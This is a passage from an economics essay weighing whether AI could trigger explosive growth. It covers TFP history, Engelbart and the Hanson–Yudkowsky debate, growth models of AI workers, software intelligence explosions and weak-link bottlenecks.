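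Jones and colleagues think the data rule out a strong upward curve but not a slight one, so they do not insist that growth is exactly linear. Output per hour curves upward even in the additive model, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to give each worker more equipment.

The information-first view depends on when the yearly addition changed. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), an earlier version of this work, extends the series back to the sixteenth century and finds three breaks. The growth rates below are calculated from its yearly additions.

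| Period | Yearly addition (TFP in 1930 = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

None of the breaks falls in the computer age. Philippon links the break around 1930 to electric light and power and the internal combustion engine, which are not information technologies.

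The early dates are rough. Before 1930 Philippon uses British income per person as a stand-in for TFP, so longer working hours would look like better technology. He also switches from British to American data in 1930, the same year as the largest break. In American data alone, the yearly addition still rises around then, but only about 3.5-fold, so some of the ninefold jump in the table probably comes from the switch in countries.

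Evidence from other countries makes it hard to defend the information-first view by arguing that computers kept the yearly addition to TFP from falling. Philippon compares additions before and after 1990, measured in hundredths of the American TFP level of 1947. The addition rose from 2.3 to 2.7 in the United States and from 2.2 to 2.8 in Sweden, and stayed at 2.6 in Denmark. It fell from 3.7 to 1.6 in the euro area and from 2.9 to 1.2 in Japan. Some of that fall came from the natural end of catching up with the United States, but the euro area and Japan both ended up well below the American figure although they could buy the same computers.

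The additive model can't show that growth will stay slow, because it did not predict the break in the 1930s and would not predict one caused by AI.

### Engelbart's plan for tools that build better tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of improving computers, an idea the Doug Engelbart Institute dates to 1951. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, treats a person at work as one part of a system that also includes physical tools, language, methods and training. Improving one part can change how the others work. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied any printed passage into a new draft. Writers could then rearrange their notes quickly, so they could keep more complicated notes and plan their work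 differently.

Douglas Engelbart recommended starting with four to six programmers, who would build tools that made them better at building tools and use each improvement to make the next. Programmers were a good choice because a program either works or doesn't, so progress would be easy to see. His team built a working system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

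This history came up when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a small group with self-improving AI could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its mutually improving tools to itself until it can dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood the most powerful invention of his century years before others did, but his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and asked why AI should be different.

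Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart thought better editing would make a writer 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the writer still has to think of good arguments. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that even 50% would not matter much unless it led to further gains. If a 50% gain leads to another 10%, and that to another 1%, the gains total about 67% and then stop. He expected a different result if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking.

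Both explanations fit the failure of one small team, but the later history of the economy favours Yudkowsky's. Engelbart's inventions did spread, and millions of people now build and use tools like them, so the large community that Hanson thought was missing exists. Engineers also design new chips on computers that run on earlier ones. Yet there has been no lasting rise in growth. Something other than the size of the community must be holding growth back, and human thinking is a reasonable candidate.

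Engelbart's admirers think nobody has given his plan a fair trial. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* maintains that people have barely begun to achieve its potential. Yudkowsky partly agrees, because he thinks few designers are as good as Engelbart. He cites the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which was unimpressive even though 43 people at Microsoft had a say in it and debated it for over a year. But an information technology that speeds up growth only when exceptional people design it is a weaker candidate for starting a new growth regime.

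### Output that the statistics miss

Kurzweil expected computers to raise growth. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that from 2002 to 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic recession.

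Kurzweil now argues that output statistics miss most of the value of information technology. The mainframe of 1963 added $3.1 million to measured output, while a far better phone adds a few hundred dollars. Many digital services are free and add only their advertising revenue to measured output. He estimates their worth by valuing the time people spend on them at the minimum wage. About 186 million American adults spend 35 minutes a day on Facebook, which he values at $287 billion a year. For all social media, at about two hours a day, the figure is more than $1 trillion.

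These sums are large, but too small to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept its 1995–2004 pace, American businesses would have produced about $2.9 trillion more in 2015. Kurzweil's method also overstates the gain, because people who scroll through Facebook would otherwise have enjoyed doing something else. Statisticians have never counted the full value of free entertainment, such as radio and television, so uncounted value can explain a slowdown only if statisticians began to miss much more of it than before.

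Mismeasurement could also affect AI, for example when people get free advice that they used to pay for. But it could hardly hide a new growth regime, because if an economy doubled its production of houses, medicines and machines every few years, the increase would appear in its output figures. FAI adds that governments cannot tax value that is never sold, so uncounted benefits would not help them pay their debts.

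### Delay, as with electric motors

Hall treats computers and the internet as the prelude to a boom that has yet to come, so his account depends on a delay. The usual precedent is electricity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but annual additions to American TFP did not jump until around 1930. Factory owners at first gained little, because they only replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. Later they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity in 1990, and the boom a few years later seemed to prove him right.

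Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson apply the same reasoning to AI. They see no contradiction between optimism about a new technology and poor productivity figures, since they expect both while firms are reorganising around it.

The comparison fits computers only in part. Businesses began to buy them in the early 1950s, so a fifty-year delay would put the gains at about 2000, during the boom. But the boom faded by 2005, while the higher yearly addition that began around 1930 has lasted to this day. If the delay is counted from the microprocessor in 1971 or the web in the 1990s instead, the gains would be due between the 2020s and the 2040s. A theory with so many possible starting dates is hard to refute. If productivity surges in the next few years, economists may therefore struggle to separate the effect of AI from the late effect of computers.

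AI's effect on growth should also be delayed wherever firms have to redesign jobs around it. The delay would matter less for a system that could take over a whole job as it stands or do much of the redesigning itself.

### Harder ideas and limited attention

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find, which could have cancelled much of the benefit of computers to researchers. The additive model counts constant additions as steady progress, which reduces the fall in research productivity since the 1930s from 41-fold to 23-fold. Jones and colleagues accept that their model does not explain the remaining fall. An AI that served only as a better research tool would face the same difficulty. The difficulty would hinder AI systems less if they did the research themselves and so restored the feedback loop between output and ideas.

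Limited human attention best explains why enormous improvements in computing had such small effects. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of her week calculating and the rest reading, talking and deciding what to build. A machine that calculates instantly lets her do 25% more. Making the machine a million times faster adds almost nothing more, because she has no calculating time left to save. Engelbart saw part of this problem in 1963, when he wrote that a person deals with the world through limited sensory and motor channels.

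Cheap computing also takes up people's attention. Social media, the source of Kurzweil's missing trillion, take up two hours of an American user's day. FAI cites a 2021 paper by Aguiar and colleagues that suggests better video games led young men to work less.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, not measurements. FAI prefers a simpler possible explanation, that each further improvement in computing is worth less to people than the last. But limited attention is one likely reason for that decline, and it fits the American record of a short boom followed by slow growth while computers kept getting cheaper.

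An AI that only advises people would run into the same limit, because a person has to frame the question, read the answer and decide whether to trust it. If an AI also did the engineer's reading and deciding, her job would no longer have that limit.

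## The case that AI would start a faster regime

If an AI system could do all of an engineer's work, a firm could run as many copies of it as it could pay for. Most arguments for a new growth regime depend on this possibility. People often confuse it with the more modest claim that AI will be a tool that helps researchers remember and reason better, much as writing and computers did.

In the idea production function, an AI tool raises θ, which measures how good each researcher is at finding ideas, while an AI worker adds to L, the number of researchers. A one-time rise in θ does not change a modern economy's long-run growth rate, but an economy that can build researchers can keep adding to L for as long as it grows. Specialists disagree about which of the two AI now resembles. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who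 see AI's growing part in AI companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

### What AI adds to stored knowledge

To fix a leaking boiler with a handbook, a mill owner has to suspect that a remedy exists, find the right book, understand it and see that the remedy fits his boiler. Printing and search engines made the book easier to find but didn't help with the other steps. A language model trained on the handbook can suggest the remedy when he describes the leak, even if he has never heard of the book. He still has to ask, and to judge whether the answer is right.

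AI also lowers the cost of passing on a skill. An experienced engineer can teach a few apprentices, slowly, and some of her knowledge is lost when she retires. Hanson pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that an employer of machine minds would train a few of them intensively and then copy the best, so that training one more would cost no more than a software update. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that the cost of training is then spread over a vast number of copies, and that employers no longer have to choose among people who differ in intelligence and diligence. Each copy has everything the original had learned. What a copy learns afterwards reaches the others only if the copy leaves them notes or the developers build that knowledge into the next version.

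If AI remains a tool, these advantages only raise θ, though perhaps by a lot. Copying matters far more if AI works unattended, because each copy then adds a researcher.

### The shortage of human time

Hanson's 2008 article makes a simple economic case for AI as a worker. Most sectors are too small for an improvement in any one of them to change the economy's growth. Human time and attention are different because every sector needs them, and Hanson calls them the one permanent shortage. He suggests that the first machine with a person's mental powers might cost billions of dollars, the next copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

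Hanson offers an explanation for why machines have replaced people for centuries without setting off explosive growth. He pictures all tasks as a landscape in which height measures people's advantage over machines. Machines do the tasks that are under water, and the water rises as machines improve. So far it has covered a few tasks at a time. When machines took over the assembly of cars in the 1920s, saddle makers earned less, but car designers became more valuable. Each advance made the remaining human work worth more, and people stayed scarce. But if a great many jobs lie at about the same height, one more small rise would cover them all.

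Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can produce machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise and educate people, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that faster pace. A faster-growing economy also uses more computers and spends more on developing them, so they improve faster still. None of these reasons requires machines to be smarter than people or to redesign themselves.

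Quadrupling growth of 3% gives only 12%, so most of Hanson's speed-up has to come from cheaper computing. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model he published in 2001 in which, under cautious assumptions, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers were improving. At 40%, the economy doubles in about two years. That would certainly be a new regime, but the doubling time is about fifty times longer than the two weeks he extrapolated from past regimes.

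His landscape best suits the machines he expected to reach human level first, software copies of human brains. These would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so they would reach human level at most tasks together. Present AI systems learn from text and practice, and they are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. They may therefore take over jobs in stages, with the remaining human tasks becoming more valuable at each stage.

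### How workers that can be built restore the loop

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines and buildings have always been accumulable, and labour was too until the demographic transition, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates to about 1880. Until then, more ideas raised output, higher output led to more people, and more people produced more ideas. Davidson argues that AI able to replace workers would restore this loop, because an economy can spend its output on building more AI systems.

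Machines alone cannot keep growth going. Davidson imagines making more and more good laptops and giving them to people around the world. Output rises until everyone has one, and any extra laptops sit unused. There would be no such limit if each laptop came with an AI able to do the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu express the idea with a short equation:

Y = A K^β

Y is output and A is technology. K is everything that investment can add to, which now includes AI workers as well as machines. β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Technology improves as before, with ideas getting harder to find, except that output now pays for the research labour. In the notation used earlier, growth speeds up if

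λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

The condition follows from the effects of a 1% rise in output. Investors can then buy 1% more machines and AI workers, which raises output by β%. Research labour also rises by 1%, which eventually raises technology, and so output, by λ/(1−φ)%. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the last. If they add up to less, each round is smaller and the gains fade.

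λ/(1−φ) is about 0.32, based on evidence from American research. β should be close to 1 if AI does all the work, because a second identical factory with identical AI staff would double output without any new idea. β is lower if output depends on things nobody can make more of, such as land. Today β is about one-third, because about two-thirds of income goes to wages. These values give the following results, assuming research spending always rises in step with output.

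| Economy | Gain from more machines and AI workers | Gain from more research | Total from 1% more output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 0.33% | 0.32% | 0.65% | Gains fade, after adding up to about 3% |
| AI does all the work | 1.00% | 0.32% | 1.32% | Growth speeds up |
| AI does all the work, fixed resources have a 20% share | 0.80% | 0.32% | 1.12% | Growth speeds up, more gradually |
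| AI does all the work, fixed resources have a 40% share | 0.60% | 0.32% | 0.92% | Gains fade, after adding up to about 12% |

The condition therefore holds if β is above 0.68. Estimates of the combined returns to labour and capital today are well above that. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this reasonably good evidence that growth would speed up after full automation. They accept that the faster growth might be brief and might end before reaching 30% a year.

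Growth probably stopped speeding up in the twentieth century because of the demographic transition, after which population no longer rose with output. Sceptics can argue instead that ideas became harder to find, and that more workers of any kind would not have helped. Davidson tested this objection in several growth models. With the diminishing returns that economists observe, growth would have kept speeding up if population had kept rising with output, and even with much milder diminishing returns, it would have stopped speeding up once population no longer did so. He does not rule out the sceptics' explanation, and his result comes from models and has never been tested in practice.

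AI does not have to match people perfectly for growth to speed up. In many of the models Davidson reviews, it is enough that some quantity of machinery, perhaps a very large one, can replace any worker. But in the model he takes from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating a fixed set of tasks once raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays high only if automation keeps moving on to new tasks or eventually covers all of them. In that model, an AI that took over one third of researchers' work and then got no further would give only a temporary boost.

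### What the growth rate could be

Economists who study explosive growth usually define it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At that pace, the economy doubles every two to three years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*).

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when copying workers could produce such growth without any help from new ideas. Technology stays constant in this version, and a fixed share of output goes into machines and AI workers. Using American figures, they find that growth exceeds 30% if

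cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost from the price of computing in 2023 and a rough figure for how much computing a human brain does, 10^15 operations a second. The answer was about $15,000 for hardware and electricity to match one person. At that cost the economy has to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

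The result is right at the threshold and is sensitive to cost. In this model, a tenfold rise in cost cuts growth by a factor of five. If the brain does ten times as much computing, also a respectable estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only about 6%, most of which would go to replacing worn-out hardware. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so falling prices would offset a tenfold error in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%, though office work and research don't require robots.

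Another doubt is whether more workers of the same quality could make existing people much richer. Twice as many people would eat twice as much food, but AI workers do not eat, so the extra output must go to the same number of human consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

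New ideas would add little at first. If this economy starts at about 30% growth, with β equal to 1, technology improving by 1% a year and research spending rising with output, the equations above imply that its growth rate takes about ten years to double. By then output is roughly fifty times larger, but technology is only about 60% better, and the rest of the increase comes from more machines and AI workers. The loop through ideas becomes the main source of acceleration only after copying has transformed the economy. The economy would never reach that stage if nobody could make enough chips, power stations and robots to sustain the first ten years of growth.

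Even a level effect could be large enough to look like a new regime. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, AI does 90% of tasks almost without limit and people do the rest. Under middling assumptions about how easily one task can substitute for another, output rises a hundredfold and then levels off. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the change took less than about 17 years. The assumption of almost unlimited AI labour is generous, since they estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force. How much the remaining tasks would hold output back is also uncertain.

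These writers' odds are personal judgements. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30% and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three, or more than 10% overall. Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth about as likely as not by 2100, but warned against confidence in that figure. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites all thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. But the survey showed them twentieth-century growth rates, did not mention earlier accelerations or AI, and did not ask about unlikely outcomes, so it is weak evidence of what they would say about an economy with AI workers.

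### A speed-up in software alone

AI will probably replace people in AI research before other kinds of research, because AI research takes place on computers. The idea that AI could build better AI dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop with two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and that workforce produces better AI systems.

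Feedback of this kind is common and need not have dramatic effects. Better computer chips, for example, have long run better tools for designing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Strictly defined, an "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

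Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that A now stands for the efficiency of AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A ∝ A^(λ − (1−φ))

Progress speeds up only if λ/(1−φ), sometimes called the returns to software, is above 1. This threshold is much higher than the 0.32 that was enough for the whole economy, because the number of chips is fixed, while factories and machines can multiply. If λ is 1 and the ratio is 2, each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 40% faster. If the ratio is instead 0.5, each doubling makes progress half as fast, and the burst fades.

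Estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that this ratio is about 5 for computer chips and about 0.14 for corn yields. The argument would require software to behave more like chips than corn. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate the ratio by dividing an observable growth rate, such as that of software efficiency, by the growth rate of research inputs. But any such estimate comes from a period when people did most of the research.

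*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also criticises the assumption that a larger number of researchers can make up for lower ability. The usual model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency, meaning research output per unit of computing on the tasks that AI already does, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, which does not help with tasks that none of them can do.

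A related problem is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Standard models assume that doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers help only to the extent that they can split the work into separate tasks and combine the results. Past data cover increases in research effort of perhaps twentyfold, so they are little guide to the effect of a ten-thousandfold increase. The essay argues that automating research would still probably produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

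Researchers also need to run experiments and train new models, which takes computing time. Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so both could keep getting shorter as progress speeds up. This answer is reasonable as long as improvements found in small experiments keep working in the largest models.

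Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated the size of such a burst. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a chance of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A million-fold gain in software efficiency might turn 30,000 AI researchers of top human ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. The forum version describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little faith in the specific numbers.

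On these odds, AI progress would most likely jump ahead by several years and then slow as people ran out of ways to get more from the same chips, which resembles a level effect. Whether world output then entered a new regime would depend on what the better AI systems did outside software. Hanson's objection to small sectors applies here, since software research is a tiny part of the economy.

### Chips, robots and factories

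Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a burst of progress in software from one that also includes chip technology and from one that also includes chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the chance that each feedback loop would be enough, by itself, to keep progress accelerating:

| Loop | How AI improves AI | Chance that it is enough by itself |
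|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms and data | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Better designs for chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | More chips, from more factories | About 80% |

The order fits the model. Progress in software depends entirely on new ideas, which get harder to find. The chip production loop is less exposed to that problem, because more factories can make more chips of an existing design. It is also likely to be the slowest to start, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a better algorithm can run on existing machines at once. Forethought gives only qualitative reasons for these figures, so they are informed guesses.

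Automating all physical production would be a much larger step. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that this would raise the growth rate dramatically even if nobody automated research, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up growth further, but might not cause such a large increase by itself.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect the two kinds of automation. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps people design better chips. Automation strengthens both this technological loop and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding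 ideas, even if neither does alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite.

The six-year figure is best treated as a sign of how strongly the loops reinforce each other, because it assumes that AI already does all software research, and because infinite growth, as in Roodman's model, marks the point where the equations stop describing a real economy. The finding that a little automation elsewhere makes such a difference is more useful, because it explains how a change in a tiny sector could spread. If the finding holds, a software burst and a new growth regime are more closely linked than they seem.

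Other researchers have tried to calculate the speed of growth from how quickly factories and other physical capital could reproduce themselves. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this rate would limit growth once AI does all the labour. Governments publish input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other, for example how much steel and electricity go into a truck. Researchers can use these tables to estimate how long the economy's mines, power stations and factories would take to build a copy of themselves. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* finds that physical output would double about once a year, and Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports the same result under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

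Hall, who extrapolated from the two past jumps in growth, also arrived at a doubling time of one year. The calculation from supply chains is a better argument because statisticians measure its inputs. It assumes that AI could do physical work, which according to AI Frontiers is fairly simple to arrange by building the necessary machinery. It also assumes that factories without people would need roughly the same materials and equipment as factories with them. Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of weeks would require factories that could copy themselves about 25 times as fast as in this calculation.

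Automation also has to be financed. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund part of today's investment, and that automation can shrink those savings before owners' savings alone can finance it. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and save a tenth of it, while owners receive 40 and save three-tenths, or 12. If continued automation costs 15 a year, it still depends on workers' savings. If AI then takes over work worth 20 a year, owners receive 60 and save 18, which is enough to finance automation without workers' savings. The move to AI labour can therefore become self-sustaining before output has grown, because it shifts income to people who invest a larger share of it.

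### Which reading of history each claim needs

The claim that AI would start a new regime as a better tool depends on something like Hall's reading of history, in which better ways of handling information led to each speed-up in growth. The record gives that reading little support, since writing, printing and computers did not visibly start new regimes. An AI that only advised people might do much more than any of these, but the best guess from the precedents is a level effect. The strongest exception is the exchange between science and technology that Mokyr describes. A reasoning tool might strengthen both sides of that exchange, though better tools have not yet stopped research productivity from falling.

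The claim that AI would start a new regime as a worker would be just as strong if, as Hanson believes, writing and computers had never changed the growth rate. Kremer's historical account supports the claim best because, as Davidson argues, AI workers would bring back a feedback that operated for most of human history.

That support depends on Kremer's account of the past, which Garfinkel disputes. But rejecting that account would not refute the case for AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with constant technology, growth reaches 30% a year without new ideas, because AI workers are cheap to make. AI Frontiers' calculation does not depend on Kremer's account either, since it is based on what today's industries buy from one another.

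A burst of progress in software alone has the least historical support, because no earlier technology did the research that improved it. Yudkowsky's argument that a machine able to rewrite itself would be unlike any previous tool comes closest to this scenario. People who expect a software explosion have to rely on estimates of the returns to software, which measure how fast people using computers have improved AI so far.

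## Whether slow tasks would hold growth down

AI workers could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas only if they could do nearly all the work. Many economists expect some tasks to stay slow for a long time, and argue that a few slow tasks can limit the growth of a whole economy, however fast everything else becomes.

### A worked example

Suppose a repair has ten steps, each of which takes a different worker an hour, so the repair takes ten hours. A machine then makes nine of the steps instant. The repair now takes one hour, a tenfold gain, and no improvement to the machine can shorten it further. If the nine idle workers help with the last step, and ten people do it ten times as fast as one, the repair takes six minutes, a hundredfold gain.

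Economists generalise this with the CES function that Hanson used to join growth regimes. Its elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), shows how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage elsewhere. For many tasks, the function is

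Y = [average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output and Y_i is the output of task i. When σ is one half, this becomes

Y = 1 / [average of 1/Y_i]

If every task starts with an output of 1 and the output of a fraction f of tasks becomes unlimited, the terms for those tasks in the harmonic mean fall to zero. The other tasks still contribute 1 − f, so total output rises to 1/(1 − f). If workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, each remaining task has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, and total output rises to 1/(1 − f)².

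| Share of tasks that become unlimited | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These are one-time gains in the level of output, so growth continues only while machines take over more tasks. When workers can move between tasks, the growth rate depends on the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If that share is 1%, output grows by 2% a year indefinitely. Growth of 30% a year requires a share of about 12%.

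Output would grow fastest as machines took over the last few tasks. If machines took over 1% of the original tasks every year, output would grow by 2.5% in the year their share rose from 20% to 21%, and by 23% in the year it rose from 90% to 91%. Output would quadruple in the year the share rose from 98% to 99%.

The model by Aghion, Jones and Jones that Davidson used applies this reasoning to research as well as production. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a published debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy explains their result with a simple case. In his example, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and each needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks a year, the people they replace supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%. The model therefore explains why a century of automation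 did not speed up growth, but it doesn't show whether AI would automate tasks fast enough to do so.

### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much such "weak links" have mattered. They find that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, who have barely improved at theirs. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

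Jones and Tonetti's historical finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation, which are its weak point. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Its answers imply that the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to about four-fifths in 2023. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

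They also calculate what AI would add if it did a whole category of work without limit. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% if σ is one half. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. But this calculation assumes that displaced workers don't move to other jobs. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%, even without new investment.

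In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation helps produce new ideas, which in turn lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

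The fast version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so it fits current data badly. The slow version is closer to explosive growth than it appears. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in a single number, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. It is 0.95 for business as a whole and about 2 for computers. At 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but too slowly for anyone alive today to see it. Weak links in this model therefore mainly postpone fast growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise writes that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

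*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to weak links, but the expected pace of automation seems to matter as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the Jones and Tonetti forecast in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Charles Jones also co-authored *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), whose extreme case has much faster automation. In that case, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that the model by Davidson and colleagues allows infinite growth despite bottlenecks if automation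 advances fast enough.

People who expect AI to become very capable can still doubt the fast scenarios. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Forecasts of AI's effect range from growth of 10–20% a year (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) to an extra 0.5% over a decade (the economist Daron Acemoglu), according to a talk summary from Princeton (2026). Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024 and still holds to it. He multiplies the share of work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work.

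According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of American work. He expects firms to automate only a quarter of this within ten years, or 5% of all work, because electricity and computers also spread slowly. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the resulting rise in TFP at about 0.55% over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 11% on the automated tasks. Output would rise by more, 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest in more equipment.

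The answer depends on these inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula. Jones and Tonetti report Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. Substitution between tasks hardly matters at this scale. If machines did 5% of tasks at no cost, the worked example would give a gain of 5%, or 11% if the workers moved to other tasks.

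Acemoglu calls the figure "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*. He accepts that models have improved faster than he expected, but says few products built on them are easy to adopt. Better models alone would not change his result much. If AI could do 60% of work instead of 20%, with the same rate of adoption and the same savings, the gain would still be about 1.7%. A large gain would also need faster adoption or much larger savings per task.

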